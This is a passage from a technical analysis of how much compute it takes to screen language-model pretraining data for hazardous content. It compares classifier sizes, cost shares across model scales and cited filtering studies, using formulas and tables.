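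- **A different threshold.** Ostendorff had to run his own classifiers on a sample because published corpora usually omit rejected pages and the full range of scores. A hazard list that records only "keep" or "remove" causes the same problem for a developer who wants a stricter filter.
- **Changed pages.** A label attached to a web address may be wrong if the page has changed since, or if a developer's extraction software recovers text that the original one missed.

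Security is another reason to limit the sharing of hazard labels. A public list of pages that teach dangerous skills would help anyone looking for them. A Bloom filter reduces this problem because it doesn't store addresses in readable form, but an attacker could still test known addresses against it. It also occasionally matches a page that isn't in its set. Such a match removes a harmless page if the set contains hazardous pages, but could let a hazardous page through if the set contains approved ones. A filter built from hazardous pages is therefore safer for pages that a screen has already read.

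Companies may keep hazard labels private and reuse them only for their own models. Each company's screening cost per model would still fall as it trained more models on the same text, but several companies would pay to screen the same pages.

### Sharing an encoder with the quality filter

A quality filter and a hazard screen can share one frozen encoder, as the two encoder-based classifiers in *Nemotron-CC* do. Computing the hazard output from a vector of 768 numbers takes about 1,500 FLOPs per page, while an encoder with 0.1 billion parameters needs about 100 billion FLOPs to process 512 tokens (arithmetic). The developer still has to pay for labels and validation.

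The marginal cost of hazard screening is the compute the developer would save by dropping the screen and keeping everything else. The full cost is the compute the screen would use if run on its own. For FineWeb-Edu's encoder, the full cost of the corpus-wide run is 6,000 H100-hours. Adding another output to the same run has a marginal cost close to zero. Splitting the run equally between two uses would assign 3,000 hours to each.

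Marginal cost is the right basis for a developer deciding whether to add a screen. The quality filter will run either way, so attributing half of its GPU time to safety could lead the developer to reject a screen that adds almost nothing to the total cost.

However, marginal cost is a poor basis for comparing published filters. Two developers could run identical hazard classifiers and report 0% and 10% because only one of them uses an encoder for quality filtering. The method also fails if both the safety team and the quality team apply it. Each can leave out the 6,000 hours because the other team needs the encoder anyway, so the hours appear in neither budget. If the developer later replaces the quality encoder with fastText, the hazard screen's marginal cost rises to the full amount although the screen hasn't changed.

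*Tracing the Evolution of Oracle Bone Characters Across Three Millennia* (2026), a paper on ancient Chinese writing, includes a rule that also applies here, that researchers shouldn't present precomputed features as free. It also counts each job only once. Developers who publish a share should follow both rules by giving the full cost and stating how much of it they already incur for another part of the pipeline.

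A hazard screen often can't share the quality classifier's encoder, for technical reasons. The SYNTH researchers, who checked their own corpus with FineWeb-Edu's released classifier, report that it reads 512 tokens, so the 6,000 H100-hours probably covered only the openings of long pages. If pages averaged 1,000 tokens, a hazard screen that also read the rest would add about as much compute as the quality pass used (own calculation).

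The vectors may also be too imprecise for hazard screening. FineWeb-Edu's classifier reached an F1 score of 82%, which combines precision (the share of selected pages that are educational) and recall (the share of educational pages that are selected). If precision and recall were equal, the classifier would miss 18% of educational pages. A hazard screen with the same miss rate might be of little use. Fine-tuning the encoder for hazards could improve the screen, but it would change the vectors that the quality output depends on, so the developer would have to retrain both outputs together or run two encoders.

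A hazard screen can reuse much less computation from a quality filter that uses fastText. Each fastText classifier has its own table of word vectors, and in the benchmark by Gowtham and colleagues, running two took twice as long as running one. Adding a fastText hazard screen therefore takes almost as much compute as running it alone, though both amounts are small.

A language model that writes labels falls between these cases. The propella-1 models write an average of 144 tokens for 18 properties, or eight per property. One more property of average length would add about 6% (8/144) to the run's GPU time if writing took all of that time, and less if reading took part of it. The developer would also have to fine-tune the model to label the new property.

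### What to divide by

The narrowest denominator is the final training run. A wider one covers all pretraining for the model, including failed runs and restarts. The widest also includes experiments on architecture, data and training methods, most of which have no visible effect on the released model.

Screening's share of compute can be much smaller when the total includes all research and development rather than only the final training run. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) examines the compute used to develop Moshi, a speech model. For each component and training phase, the final run took between 0.9% and 15.5% of all research and development compute. Failed runs and ablation studies, which test the effect of changing one part of a system, each took about a tenth of development compute. These ratios imply that a screen using 10% as much compute as a final run would take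 0.09% to 1.55% of all research and development compute.

A developer who counts failed runs and research in training compute should also count the screen's development in screening compute. In the table below, the hypothetical screen takes 2,080 GPU-hours, and its development takes another 3,600, enough for three of *Ultra-FineWeb*'s 100-billion-token tests. The final training run takes 20,800 GPU-hours. The other two columns assume that failed runs and restarts add a quarter to pretraining compute, and that the final run makes up a tenth of all research compute. All the shares are calculated.

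| Cost of screening | Final run | All pretraining | All research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus-wide run only | 10% | 8% | 1% |
| Corpus-wide run and development | 27% | 22% | 2.7% |

The 1% in the top right is misleadingly low, because it compares one successful screening run with every experiment the developer carried out. The 27% in the bottom left is misleadingly high, because it includes experiments on the filter but none on the model. The other two figures are consistent comparisons. The 10% is easier to reproduce and compare between developers, and the 2.7% is better for planning a research budget.

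Final-run compute is the best default denominator for a published share because outsiders can often estimate it from the number of parameters and tokens. Research totals depend on what a company counts as research, and few companies publish them. The developer should separately report the compute used to develop the filter, in GPU-hours, so readers can add it if they need to.

A reported share also needs to state whether training compute includes training after pretraining. In the SYNTH comparison, fine-tuning the two models trained on ordinary text took about 4 GPU-hours each, compared with roughly 1,000 for pretraining, so including it would barely change the share. Extensive reinforcement learning could make the total much larger, which would lower the screening share even with the same corpus and filter.

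### A checklist for published shares

The questions below apply to any published figure. The right-hand column answers them for the 0.83% in *Deep Ignorance*.

| Question | Answer for the 0.83% |
|---|---|
| Is the share in FLOPs, GPU-hours or money? | FLOPs |
| How large is the pool compared with the training set? | About the same size |
| How much of each document does the classifier read? | All of it, in chunks, but only for documents that the blocklist escalates |
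| Does the figure include building the classifier? | Yes, and this makes up most of it |
| Does it include abandoned versions and models trained to test the filter? | The published breakdown has no line for either |
| How many models share the cost? | One |
| Is it a full or a marginal cost? | Full, with no encoder shared with a quality filter |
| What is the denominator? | One final run, including recomputation to save memory |

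## How the share changes with model scale

O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering's share of compute was 0.83% for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens. Many developers now train much larger models on far more text. The researchers say the share may fall for larger models, but they don't estimate by how much. That can be calculated from the rules for counting FLOPs.

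### Deriving the share

Suppose a developer trains a model of N parameters on D tokens and has r tokens in the pool for each of them. A cheap first filter passes a fraction f of the pool to a classifier with n parameters (without such a filter, f is 1). Classifying takes 2n × f × r × D FLOPs and training takes 6ND. Dividing the first by the second cancels D and leaves the running part of the share:

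running part = r × f × n ÷ (3N)

Building the classifier takes another F FLOPs, regardless of the pool's size. F includes generating the teacher labels and any synthetic documents, and training the classifier.

one-off part = F ÷ (6ND)

The share is the sum of the two. This assumes the first filter uses no compute, which is accurate for a blocklist when compute is measured in FLOPs but not in GPU-hours.

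If the classifier stays the same, doubling the size of the language model halves the running part. Doubling the amount of training text leaves the running part unchanged, because the compute for classification and the compute for training both double. The one-off part halves in both cases.

The change in the share therefore depends on whether the developer uses extra training compute for a larger model, more text, or both. If D grows in proportion to N, training compute grows as the square of N, so the running part falls in inverse proportion to the square root of training compute. With a hundred times the compute, a developer can train a model ten times larger on ten times as much text. The running part then falls to a tenth and the one-off part to a hundredth. If the developer instead uses all the extra compute to train a model of the same size on more text, the running part does not fall.

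All entries in the table below are calculated, assuming that the classifier reads every training token once (r = f = 1). The last column uses the 1.84 × 10²⁰ FLOPs it took to build the biology filter, and assumes 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that the Chinchilla study found most efficient.

| Parameters in the language model | Running part, 0.1-billion-parameter encoder | Running part, 0.4-billion-parameter encoder | One-off part |
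|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.3% | 13% | 153% |
| 7 billion | 0.48% | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| 70 billion | 0.048% | 0.19% | 0.031% |
| 400 billion | 0.0083% | 0.033% | 0.001% |

For the smallest model, building this filter would take more compute than training the model. Filtering will take a far higher share of training compute for a research group that tests filters on small models than for a company that applies the same filter to a large model.

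The split between the compute for building the filter and the compute for running it depends only on how much text the classifier has to process, not on N. Running the biology filter took about 0.14 billion FLOPs per token, averaged over the whole pool, including text the classifier never read. At that rate, running the filter takes more compute than building it once the pool exceeds about 1.3 trillion tokens (arithmetic). A developer with a smaller pool can save the most compute by reducing what goes into labels and synthetic documents, and one with a larger pool by reducing the fraction of text escalated or the size of the encoder.

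Multiplying the running part by training utilisation and dividing by screening utilisation converts it to GPU-hours on the same GPU model. If screening utilisation is a tenth of training utilisation, running the 0.4-billion-parameter encoder would take 19% as many GPU-hours as training a 7-billion-parameter model, and 1.9% as many as training a 70-billion-parameter one. The share still falls as 1/N, as long as neither utilisation changes with scale.

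### The biology filter at the scale of Apertus

Few developers publish both the FLOPs and the GPU-hours of a large training run. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) gives both for Apertus, two open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters from a Swiss public research consortium. The consortium trained each model on 15 trillion tokens.

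Training the larger model took an estimated 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, 7% more than the 6ND rule gives. Most of the difference is attention, which works out to a sixteenth of the other compute under the T/8D rule, where T is the input length (4,096 tokens) and D is the model's width (8,192). The run took about 6 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's GH200, which combines a CPU with a GPU of the same generation as the H100.

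The next table applies the biology filter's rates to 15 trillion tokens. The last two columns are calculated.

| | Biology filter, 550 billion tokens | Same rate, 15 trillion tokens | Share of training Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the filter, FLOPs | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 0.031% |
| Building the filter, FLOPs | 1.84 × 10²⁰ | 1.84 × 10²⁰ | 0.003% |
| Filtering run, GPU-hours | 2,880 | 78,500 | 1.3% |

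Filtering would take about 0.03% of the larger model's training FLOPs, compared with 1.16% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, when both training figures leave out recomputation. The share spent running the filter is 11 times smaller, mostly because the language model is ten times larger. The share spent building the filter, which is done only once, is about 300 times smaller because the training text also grew 27-fold. Building the filter took 70% of the filtering compute in the original project and would take 8% here (our calculation).

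In GPU-hours, the share falls from 18% to 1.3%, a factor of 14. This is a larger drop than the running part's in FLOPs because the GPUs training Apertus did less useful work per second. They averaged about 312 trillion useful FLOP/s, against about 402 trillion in the biology project if recomputation doesn't count as useful (arithmetic). Part of the drop in GPU-hours therefore comes from slower training rather than from screening that takes less compute.

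These percentages depend on several assumptions, the first being that the pool is the same size as the training set. This is reasonable for a screen that runs after quality filtering, because the datasets Hernández-Cano and colleagues list for the run hold roughly 15 trillion tokens, before subtracting any overlap between them.

The second assumption, that the blocklist would escalate the same fraction of text, is harder to defend. About 40% of Apertus's training text is in languages other than English. An English blocklist would escalate little of that text and miss much of its hazardous material. A proper screen would need terms, labels and an encoder that cover those languages. If building that filter took ten times as much compute, the total would still be only about 0.06% of training FLOPs (arithmetic).

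The GPU-hours also reflect inefficiencies in the original run, including any time the GPUs spent waiting for the blocklist search. At 10% utilisation, the classifier would need about 5,900 GPU-hours, or 0.1% of the training total.

The 6 million GPU-hours leave out failures, downtime and early performance problems. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that a realistic run, with overheads, takes about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs. That works out to 8.8 million GPU-hours, which would reduce the share from 1.3% to 0.9%.

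Screening can cost more even when it takes a smaller share of training compute. At the invented price of $2 per GPU-hour, screening Apertus's training text this way would cost $157,000, against $5,760 for the original run. It would take about 41 days on the original 80 H100s, or about 19 hours on 4,096 similar GPUs (arithmetic).

Screening would take the same amount of compute for the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, which also trained on 15 trillion tokens, but its share of training compute would be much higher. At one point in the model's training, each GPU processed 6,960 tokens per second. At that speed, the full training run takes about 600,000 GPU-hours, and screening's share is 13%. Screening the corpus once for both models would take 1.2% of their combined GPU-hours (our calculation).

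The smaller model also shows how faster training can raise the screen's share. Hernández-Cano and colleagues switched it to 8-bit arithmetic partway through training, which raised throughput by 26%. If the whole run had gone at that speed, the screen's share would have been 17% by calculation, unless the developers had also sped up the classifier. They returned to the earlier format when the model's training loss rose after another 300 billion tokens.

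The Apertus team screened for toxic text, using the same classifiers for both model sizes. They used XLM-R base, the encoder also used in the Gaperon run, to turn each document into a vector, then trained a small classifier on those vectors for each of nine languages. They removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language.

The screened documents came from FineWeb, which has 15 trillion tokens, and its multilingual counterpart FineWeb-2, which has 47 trillion. If the encoder's layers hold 0.1 billion parameters, processing every token of both would take 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs. That upper limit is 0.18% of training compute for the larger model and 1.7% for the smaller one. The true shares must be lower, because the team screened only eight of FineWeb-2's 1,811 languages.

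### Energy figures from the Noor project

The training compute for Apertus is a real figure, but the screening compute above is an extrapolation. The best record of a pipeline and models from the same project is older. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues, 2022) estimated the energy used by a project to build Arabic language models. The paper was presented at a workshop in May 2022 and reached arXiv only in October 2026, but its figures describe 2022 hardware and methods.

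The team processed 21 Common Crawl snapshots and a smaller collection of selected text. The pipeline removed duplicates, identified the language of each document and scored its quality with a reference language model trained on Wikipedia. This took 381 hours on 768 CPU cores. Lakim and colleagues estimated the cluster's power at 5.6 kilowatts and added 10% for cooling and other overheads, which gives 2.35 megawatt-hours (MWh).

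They then planned four models, each trained on the same 150 billion tokens. The training energies below are theirs, and the ratios are calculated.

| Parameters | Training energy | Data processing ÷ training | Same ratio without data-centre overheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 2.1 MWh | 112% | 137% |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 MWh | 49% | 67% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.8 MWh | 20% | 27% |
| 13 billion | 22.9 MWh | 10% | 14% |

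The last column matters because the jobs ran in different places, where overheads added 10% to the energy for data processing, 35% to training the smallest model and 50% to training the others. Without these overheads, the ratio falls by a factor of 9.8 as the model grows tenfold, which is very close to 1/N scaling.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lakim and colleagues calculated the training energy for every model from the 6ND rule and a throughput of about 100 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, so the ratio was bound to fall at about this rate. The 381 hours that a real pipeline took to run are more informative. Based on that running time, data processing comes to a tenth of the training energy even for a 13-billion-parameter model, far above the encoder shares in the first table.

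Most of that gap probably exists because the figure covers all preprocessing, and the pipeline had no separate hazard screen. The pipeline could identify 176 languages and score quality in 48 of them, so much of its work did not benefit an Arabic model. Lakim and colleagues point out that the energy used could be spread over later projects. Even without later projects, data processing comes to only 5.6% of the energy for training all four models, by our calculation.

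The share also depends on whether it is measured in energy or money. The pipeline used about 293,000 core-hours, which would cost $14,600 at an invented price of 5 cents each. Training the largest model took 33,000 A100-hours, which would cost $66,000 at $2 each. Data processing then works out to 22% of the training cost, twice its share of the energy. Storing and moving the project's data and models took another 3.5 MWh, more than processing the text did.

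### When the classifier grows too

So far n has stayed fixed while N grew, but a developer might use a larger judge for a larger model. If the judge always has a tenth as many parameters as the model, n/(3N) is 1/30, so one pass over the training text takes 3.3% of training FLOPs at any scale.

The Apertus models could serve as such a pair. Using the 8-billion-parameter model to read all 15 trillion tokens for the 70-billion-parameter one would take 3.6% of the larger model's training FLOPs, before counting instructions and answers. With the illustrative 500 tokens of instructions and 100 of answer for each 1,000-token page, this rises to 5.7%. The share in GPU-hours would probably be higher still, because models generate text slowly. A first filter that passed on 8.42% of the tokens would reduce the 5.7% to about 0.5% (own calculation).

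The share still falls if the classifier grows more slowly than the model. Suppose the classifier's parameter count n grows as the square root of the model's parameter count N, starting from a 0.4-billion-parameter encoder for a 7-billion-parameter model. A 70-billion-parameter model then gets an encoder of about 1.3 billion parameters, and the running part falls from 1.9% to 0.6%, compared with 0.19% if the encoder stayed the same size (arithmetic). The formula gives the compute for each choice of classifier size, but it can't be used to determine whether larger models need better classifiers.

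### Active parameters

A model's advertised size can also make the share look smaller than it is. For mixture-of-experts models, which Lakim and colleagues recommend for saving energy, N in the formula counts only the active parameters, so training takes less compute than the advertised size suggests.

A 0.4-billion-parameter encoder that reads the training text once uses compute equal to 0.67% of the training FLOPs of a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active. That is 20 times the 0.033% share for a dense model with 400 billion parameters (arithmetic). For Beam, which has 23.4 billion active parameters, the share is 0.57%. The screening share may therefore rise when a developer moves from a dense 70-billion-parameter model to a mixture-of-experts model with many more total parameters.

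The same rule applies to the judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which Minder and colleagues used to write comments. Going by its name, it has 35 billion parameters and activates about 3 billion, so it needs roughly as many FLOPs per token as a dense 3-billion-parameter model.

### More hazards and larger pools

The biology filter covers one kind of hazard. If a developer screens for four more and trains a separate encoder for each, all five encoders have to process the text, so running them takes five times as much compute. Five 0.4-billion-parameter encoders processing the whole corpus would take 0.95% of training FLOPs for a 70-billion-parameter model (calculated). One shared encoder with five outputs would process the text only once.

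Each additional blocklist escalates more text. Five lists that each escalate 8.42% of the tokens would together escalate up to 42%. The total would be lower if the lists often flagged the same documents, as those for biology and chemistry might.

Larger pools raise the share in the same way, and stricter quality filters lead to larger pools. In the first three stages of training Apertus, the quality filter kept the best 33% of the text in 20 widely used languages other than English. In the last two stages, it kept the best 10%. A hazard screen that ran before this filter would read about three tokens for each one kept in the first three stages and about ten in the last two. That increase is enough to offset the effect of a threefold increase in model size on the share.

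However, r can't keep rising, because the web is finite. In 2022, Lakim and colleagues expected their 21 snapshots to provide enough text in widely used languages even for a trillion-parameter model. Developers now use much more text than the group expected, but once a developer has screened every page in the archive, only new pages are left to screen.

From then on, the pool no longer grows with D, so the running part of the share falls in inverse proportion to training compute, as the one-off part does, rather than to its square root. Running a 0.1-billion-parameter encoder over all 240 trillion tokens that Li and colleagues extracted from Common Crawl would take 4.8 × 10²² FLOPs. That is 0.7% of the training compute for Apertus 70B, and would be 0.07% for a run with ten times the compute (our calculation).

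### An image study where screening took longer than training

The share can exceed 100% when the judge is larger than the model it screens for. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter text-to-image model on collections with between 0% and 9.6% unsafe images to study how those images affect the model.

The labels used to build these collections came from LlavaGuard, a judge model with 7 billion parameters, which took about 370 H100-hours to label 7.94 million images. The 21 pretraining runs in the first round of experiments took about 2,581 H100-hours, or 123 each on average, so labelling used about three times as much compute as an average run.

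Much of the high share comes from the judge having almost six times as many parameters as the image generator. Repetition during training lowered the share, because each run used 25.6 million images and so went through the largest collections about three times, while the judge read each image once. The text formula would give 60% for these numbers if the judge and the generator processed the same number of tokens per image. The measured share is five times higher, so the formula does not estimate the share well for images.

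Even here, the share falls as the model grows. Two of the 21 runs trained a generator with 3.6 billion parameters, and the other 19 trained a smaller one. If GPU time is proportional to parameters, a run took about 103 hours for the smaller generator and 310 for the larger. Labelling took 3.6 times as long as one small run and 1.2 times as long as one large run. On the same assumption, and with the same images and training steps, a generator would need about 43 billion parameters for labelling to take 10% as long as training. All 21 runs could use the same labels, and labelling took 14% as many GPU-hours as the runs combined.

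Friedrich and colleagues later raised the total by running three more safety classifiers over the 7.94 million images and all four over 1.5 million images from the web. This screening took about 1,500 hours on Nvidia's newer GB200 GPUs, compared with about 1,000 for the 11 pretraining runs in that round.

The experiments also showed that the proportion of unsafe training images mattered more than their number. Models trained on 1 million and 8 million images, with 1.2% unsafe in both cases, produced unsafe images at similar rates, 21.5% and 20.6%, mostly in response to prompts designed to elicit them. When the researchers put all 96,000 unsafe images from the larger collection into a collection of 1 million, the rate rose to 26.2%. If text behaves the same way, removing a fixed number of hazardous pages won't be enough as a corpus grows, so a developer with a larger corpus can't screen a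 smaller share of it.

Tripling the generator's size made little difference to how well filtering worked, so over this narrow range the larger model did not need a better classifier. With the original data, the unsafe rate was 20.6% for the smaller generator and 19.7% for the larger. Removing every image that LlavaGuard flagged lowered the rates to 16.6% and 16.3%.

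## How much compute a more accurate classifier is worth

Running a 0.4-billion-parameter encoder over the training text of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 0.19% of training FLOPs. A classifier ten times larger would take about ten times as much, or 1.9%. Whether the larger classifier is worth the extra compute depends on how many more hazardous documents it finds and what the model would have learned from them.

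### Anthropic's comparison of methods

Chen and colleagues tried six ways of detecting text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method that uses the least compute is a string match, which scores a document by how densely it mentions names from a list of harmful entities. fastText uses more compute, but is still "orders of magnitude cheaper" than the next method, a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples. Chen and colleagues say only that this model is much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

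The remaining methods use Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far more expensive model. In one, Sonnet checks each document against written rules. In another, called holdout loss, two versions of a model process the same document, but only one has been exposed to weapons-related text. If that version predicts the document much better than the other, the document probably resembles the weapons-related text. This takes two passes through a large model per document, though neither pass generates text.

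Sonnet with written rules reached an F1 score of 0.96, and the fine-tuned small model reached 0.94. If precision equals recall for both, Sonnet would miss 4% of harmful documents and the small model would miss 6%. Chen and colleagues judged Sonnet too expensive to run over the whole corpus and used the small model. They did not publish GPU-hours, parameter counts or the corpus size, so nobody outside Anthropic can calculate what share of training compute screening would take with either model.

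The F1 scores come from synthetic documents. A version of Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a public test of weapons-related knowledge. Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions. Real web pages are messier, and far fewer of them are harmful. Suppose half of the test documents were harmful, so that the small model wrongly flags 6% of harmless ones. If one web page in a thousand is hazardous, the small model would flag about 940 hazardous pages and 60,000 harmless ones per million. Sonnet would flag about 960 hazardous pages and 40,000 harmless ones (all calculated).

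Chen and colleagues also tested a two-step filter that adds Sonnet to the small model. It did worse than the small model alone and slightly raised performance on weapons questions, which the filter was meant to lower.

The researchers suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones Sonnet had scored best on. They also suspect that harm is hard to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn to recognize it from examples. The filter's two-step structure may have added to the problem. If the filter removes only documents that both steps flag, the second step can only return documents to the training set, and every hazardous one it returns is a new error.

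Letting either the string match or the small model flag a document did not consistently improve on the small model alone. The small model may already have caught most documents that contain the listed names.

In the end, they used the small model alone. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the trained model's advantage over chance. They decided between the filters by training new models on filtered text. A developer who skips this step to save compute could choose the classifier that uses more compute and get a worse filter.

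### How F1 rises with classifier size

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Rathi and Radford, gives the figures that Chen and colleagues leave out. Rathi and Radford removed medical text as a stand-in for hazardous text because their models were too small to show dangerous capabilities. Their main classifier scores each token rather than each document.

The meaning of a token often depends on the words after it as well as those before it. For example, "virus" can appear in a text on medicine or on computer security. Rathi and Radford therefore trained pairs of small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left. A linear layer combines their internal vectors for each token and outputs a score.

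The final classifier is a pair of models, one for each direction, with about 448 million parameters in total. That is slightly more than ModernBERT-Large, the 395-million-parameter encoder it outperformed. The paper gives the classifier's size as 224 million, and it isn't obvious whether that covers one direction or both. The 122 million given for an earlier version is the total for two 61-million-parameter models. But the appendix lists a single model with 224 million parameters, 14 layers and a width of 896. Fourteen layers of that width hold about 135 million parameters, and a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens adds 90 million, which gives about 224 million for one direction.

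Many of the 448 million parameters are vocabulary embeddings, which take almost no arithmetic when the model only outputs a score. The table therefore also gives the number of parameters in the layers alone, calculated from each model's depth and width. The F1 scores are for web pages from FineWeb-Edu.

| Classifier | All parameters | Parameters in layers | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-Large, existing general encoder | 395 million | 344 million | 0.812 |
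| Small encoder trained on FineWeb-Edu | 65 million | 42 million | 0.834 |
| Pair of 61-million-parameter models, FineWeb-Edu | 122 million | 34 million | 0.880 |
| Same pair, half of the training text from medical papers | 122 million | 34 million | 0.877 |
| Pair of 113-million-parameter models, half medical papers | 226 million | 98 million | 0.885 |
| Pair of 224-million-parameter models, half medical papers | 448 million | 270 million | 0.894 |

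Design affected accuracy more than size did. The smallest pair uses about a tenth as much compute per token as ModernBERT-Large. If precision equals recall, it misses about 12% of medical tokens, compared with 19% for ModernBERT-Large. The largest pair uses eight times as much compute as the smallest and, by the same calculation, still misses about 11%. Adding medical papers to the training text improved F1 on the validation set, which was mostly academic papers, but not on web pages.

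These returns may still be worth having, even though they look poor, because the eightfold increase starts from a very small amount. For a 70-billion-parameter model, it would raise the compute used to run the classifier from 0.016% to 0.13% of training FLOPs (calculated).

### Is it a small fraction of pretraining compute?

Rathi and Radford say that running their classifiers takes a small fraction of pretraining compute. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the claim is true only towards the upper end of that range. All figures below are calculated and cover one pass of the final pair of classifiers over each model's training text.

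| Parameters in the trained model | Share counting layers only | Share counting all parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 61 million | 147% | 245% |
| 521 million | 17% | 29% |
| 1.8 billion | 5.0% | 8.2% |
| 70 billion (not trained in the study) | 0.13% | 0.21% |

The layers-only figures are probably closer to the amount of arithmetic the job needs. The actual amount could be even lower, because Rathi and Radford took the vectors from whichever layer gave the best classifier, and any later layers don't have to run. They also trained several models on the same source of text, so one set of labels could serve many of them.

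Building the classifier takes additional compute. Each small model was trained on four times the usual amount of text for its size. For the final pair, that meant about 18 billion tokens in each direction and 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs in total, or 12% of the compute for training the 1.8-billion-parameter model on the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Running the pair once would bring the total to 17% to 20%. The one-off work for the biology filter by O'Brien and colleagues took almost four times as many FLOPs as building the pair.

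Rathi and Radford got their labels from a larger model, the open language model Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into many separate features, and selected about 600 features related to medicine. They then labelled tokens that strongly activated at least two of these features, along with suitable neighbouring tokens. They considered this to take too much compute for the whole corpus. Running the full 9-billion-parameter model over the text would take 165% of the FLOPs needed to train their 1.8-billion-parameter model (arithmetic).

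### What classification errors do to the trained model

A higher F1 score is useful only if it changes what the model learns. Rathi and Radford tested this by filtering the same corpus with each classifier in the first table. They set each classifier's threshold to remove exactly 20% of tokens, so none could do better by removing more text. In models of up to 521 million parameters, filtering with more accurate classifiers was better at suppressing medical ability while preserving other abilities.

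The researchers also flipped some of the best classifier's labels at random. Before any flipping, this classifier disagreed with 11% of the reference labels. That is not its true error rate, because the reference labels also contain errors. Flipping 5% of its labels would raise the disagreement to about 15% (our calculation). Small increases above 11% made filtering much less effective, but further increases mattered less once the rate was high. This favours using more compute to improve a classifier that is already good.

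A developer with a poor classifier can also lower the threshold and remove more text. This worked in the experiments because an aggressive filter removes nearly all of the target text but leaves much of the useful text, and larger models can learn enough from what remains. The developer loses useful text instead of using more compute. Rathi and Radford found that the most aggressive filters also made models worse at everything else.

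Scoring tokens instead of documents may be a better use of a classifier than making it larger. The document classifier in the study uses the same 224-million-parameter pair as the token classifier, so the two need about the same compute to run. The document classifier has a higher F1 score, 0.941, but its task is easier. About three-quarters of documents contained some medical tokens, and only half of the tokens in the documents it flagged were medical. Removing the flagged documents therefore discards useful text and leaves medical passages in the rest.

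Document filtering slowed the 1.8-billion-parameter model's learning of medicine about 30-fold, and removing tokens slowed it more than 7,000-fold, measured by how much less compute an unfiltered model needs to do equally well. The 7,000 figure is less certain. The largest model used only about 890 times as much compute as the smallest (arithmetic), so the figure seems to depend on extending the trend to models smaller than those in the main experiment.

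Better labels can also matter more than a larger classifier. Rathi and Radford used a weak 13-million-parameter pair to label text, then trained the 224-million-parameter pair on those labels. The larger token classifier outperformed its teacher, but the larger document classifier did worse than its teacher. A developer who filters whole documents may therefore gain nothing from a larger classifier unless the labels improve.

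Medicine is an imperfect substitute for weapons-related biology. It makes up a large part of educational web text, while hazardous passages are rare, so a test on medicine can't show how much a model learns from the few pages a filter misses. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that very capable models could acquire a dangerous ability from a few missed examples. If so, a lower miss rate would become more valuable with scale.

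Classification errors could do more damage in methods that use the labels for more than removing documents. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with suppression, which trains the model against the target text. The filter removes the highest-scoring medical documents, which contain 20% of tokens, and suppression uses the top 5%. A document that the classifier misses stays in ordinary training and is left out of the suppression data. The experiments used models of up to 1.03 billion parameters and did not systematically vary classifier quality, so they don't show how accurate the classifier has to be.

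### Putting scoring and training in one budget

Research on selecting useful training data has a formal rule for when an expensive scorer is worth running. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, charge scoring and training to the same budget:

C(k) = c × k + the cost of scoring every example in the dataset

Here k is the number of examples the developer selects, and c is the compute needed to train on one of them. Selecting fewer examples lowers the first term but not the second, because the scorer has to process an example before rejecting it.

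By the same formula as for the screening share, one pass through a scorer as large as the trained model takes as much compute as training on a third of the dataset. If the trained model is ten times larger than the scorer, the fraction is a thirtieth. The scorer can reduce total compute only if it lets the developer drop a larger fraction of the training data than this.

Yin and Rush tested this by fine-tuning more than 600 models on subsets of 95.7 million tokens of instructions and answers. They compared random selection with four scoring methods. BM25 scores texts by the words they share with examples of the target task, and a small embedding model compares texts by their vectors. The perplexity method measures how well a 7-billion-parameter model predicts each example. LESS, which uses the most compute, uses a model of the same size to calculate how training on an example would affect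 the target task.

The table covers one case, in which the developer keeps 5% of the data. The scoring figures are from Yin and Rush. The last two columns give the total compute for scoring and training as a percentage of the compute needed to train on all the data, calculated from Yin and Rush's FLOPs per token.

| Method | Scoring FLOPs | Total, 7-billion-parameter model | Total, 70-billion-parameter model |
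|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1 × 10⁸ | 5% | 5% |
| Small embedding model | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ | 6% | 5.1% |
| Perplexity | 1.53 × 10¹⁸ | 39% | 8.2% |
| LESS | 8.27 × 10¹⁸ | 189% | 22% |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, using LESS takes almost twice as much compute as training on all the data. The perplexity method takes 39% as much, so the 5% of the data it selects has to produce a better model than a BM25 selection almost eight times larger. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the BM25 selection is only 1.6 times larger, because scoring takes the same amount of compute while training takes about eleven times as much as it does for the smaller model.

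The experimental results were consistent with this. BM25 and the small embedding model gave the best results for their compute at 7 billion parameters and were still preferable at 13 billion. At 70 billion, perplexity and LESS overtook them. From curves fitted to the two smaller sizes, Yin and Rush estimate that the trained model has to be about five times larger than the scorer for the perplexity method to be worth its compute, and ten times larger for LESS.

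These ratios are rough. The fitted formula predicts performance from total compute, so predicted performance rises with the compute used for scoring even if no training follows. The study also covers only fine-tuning, and Yin and Rush say they did not test classifier-based selection. A fastText or small-encoder filter needs about as much compute as their lighter methods, but it may not follow the same curve.

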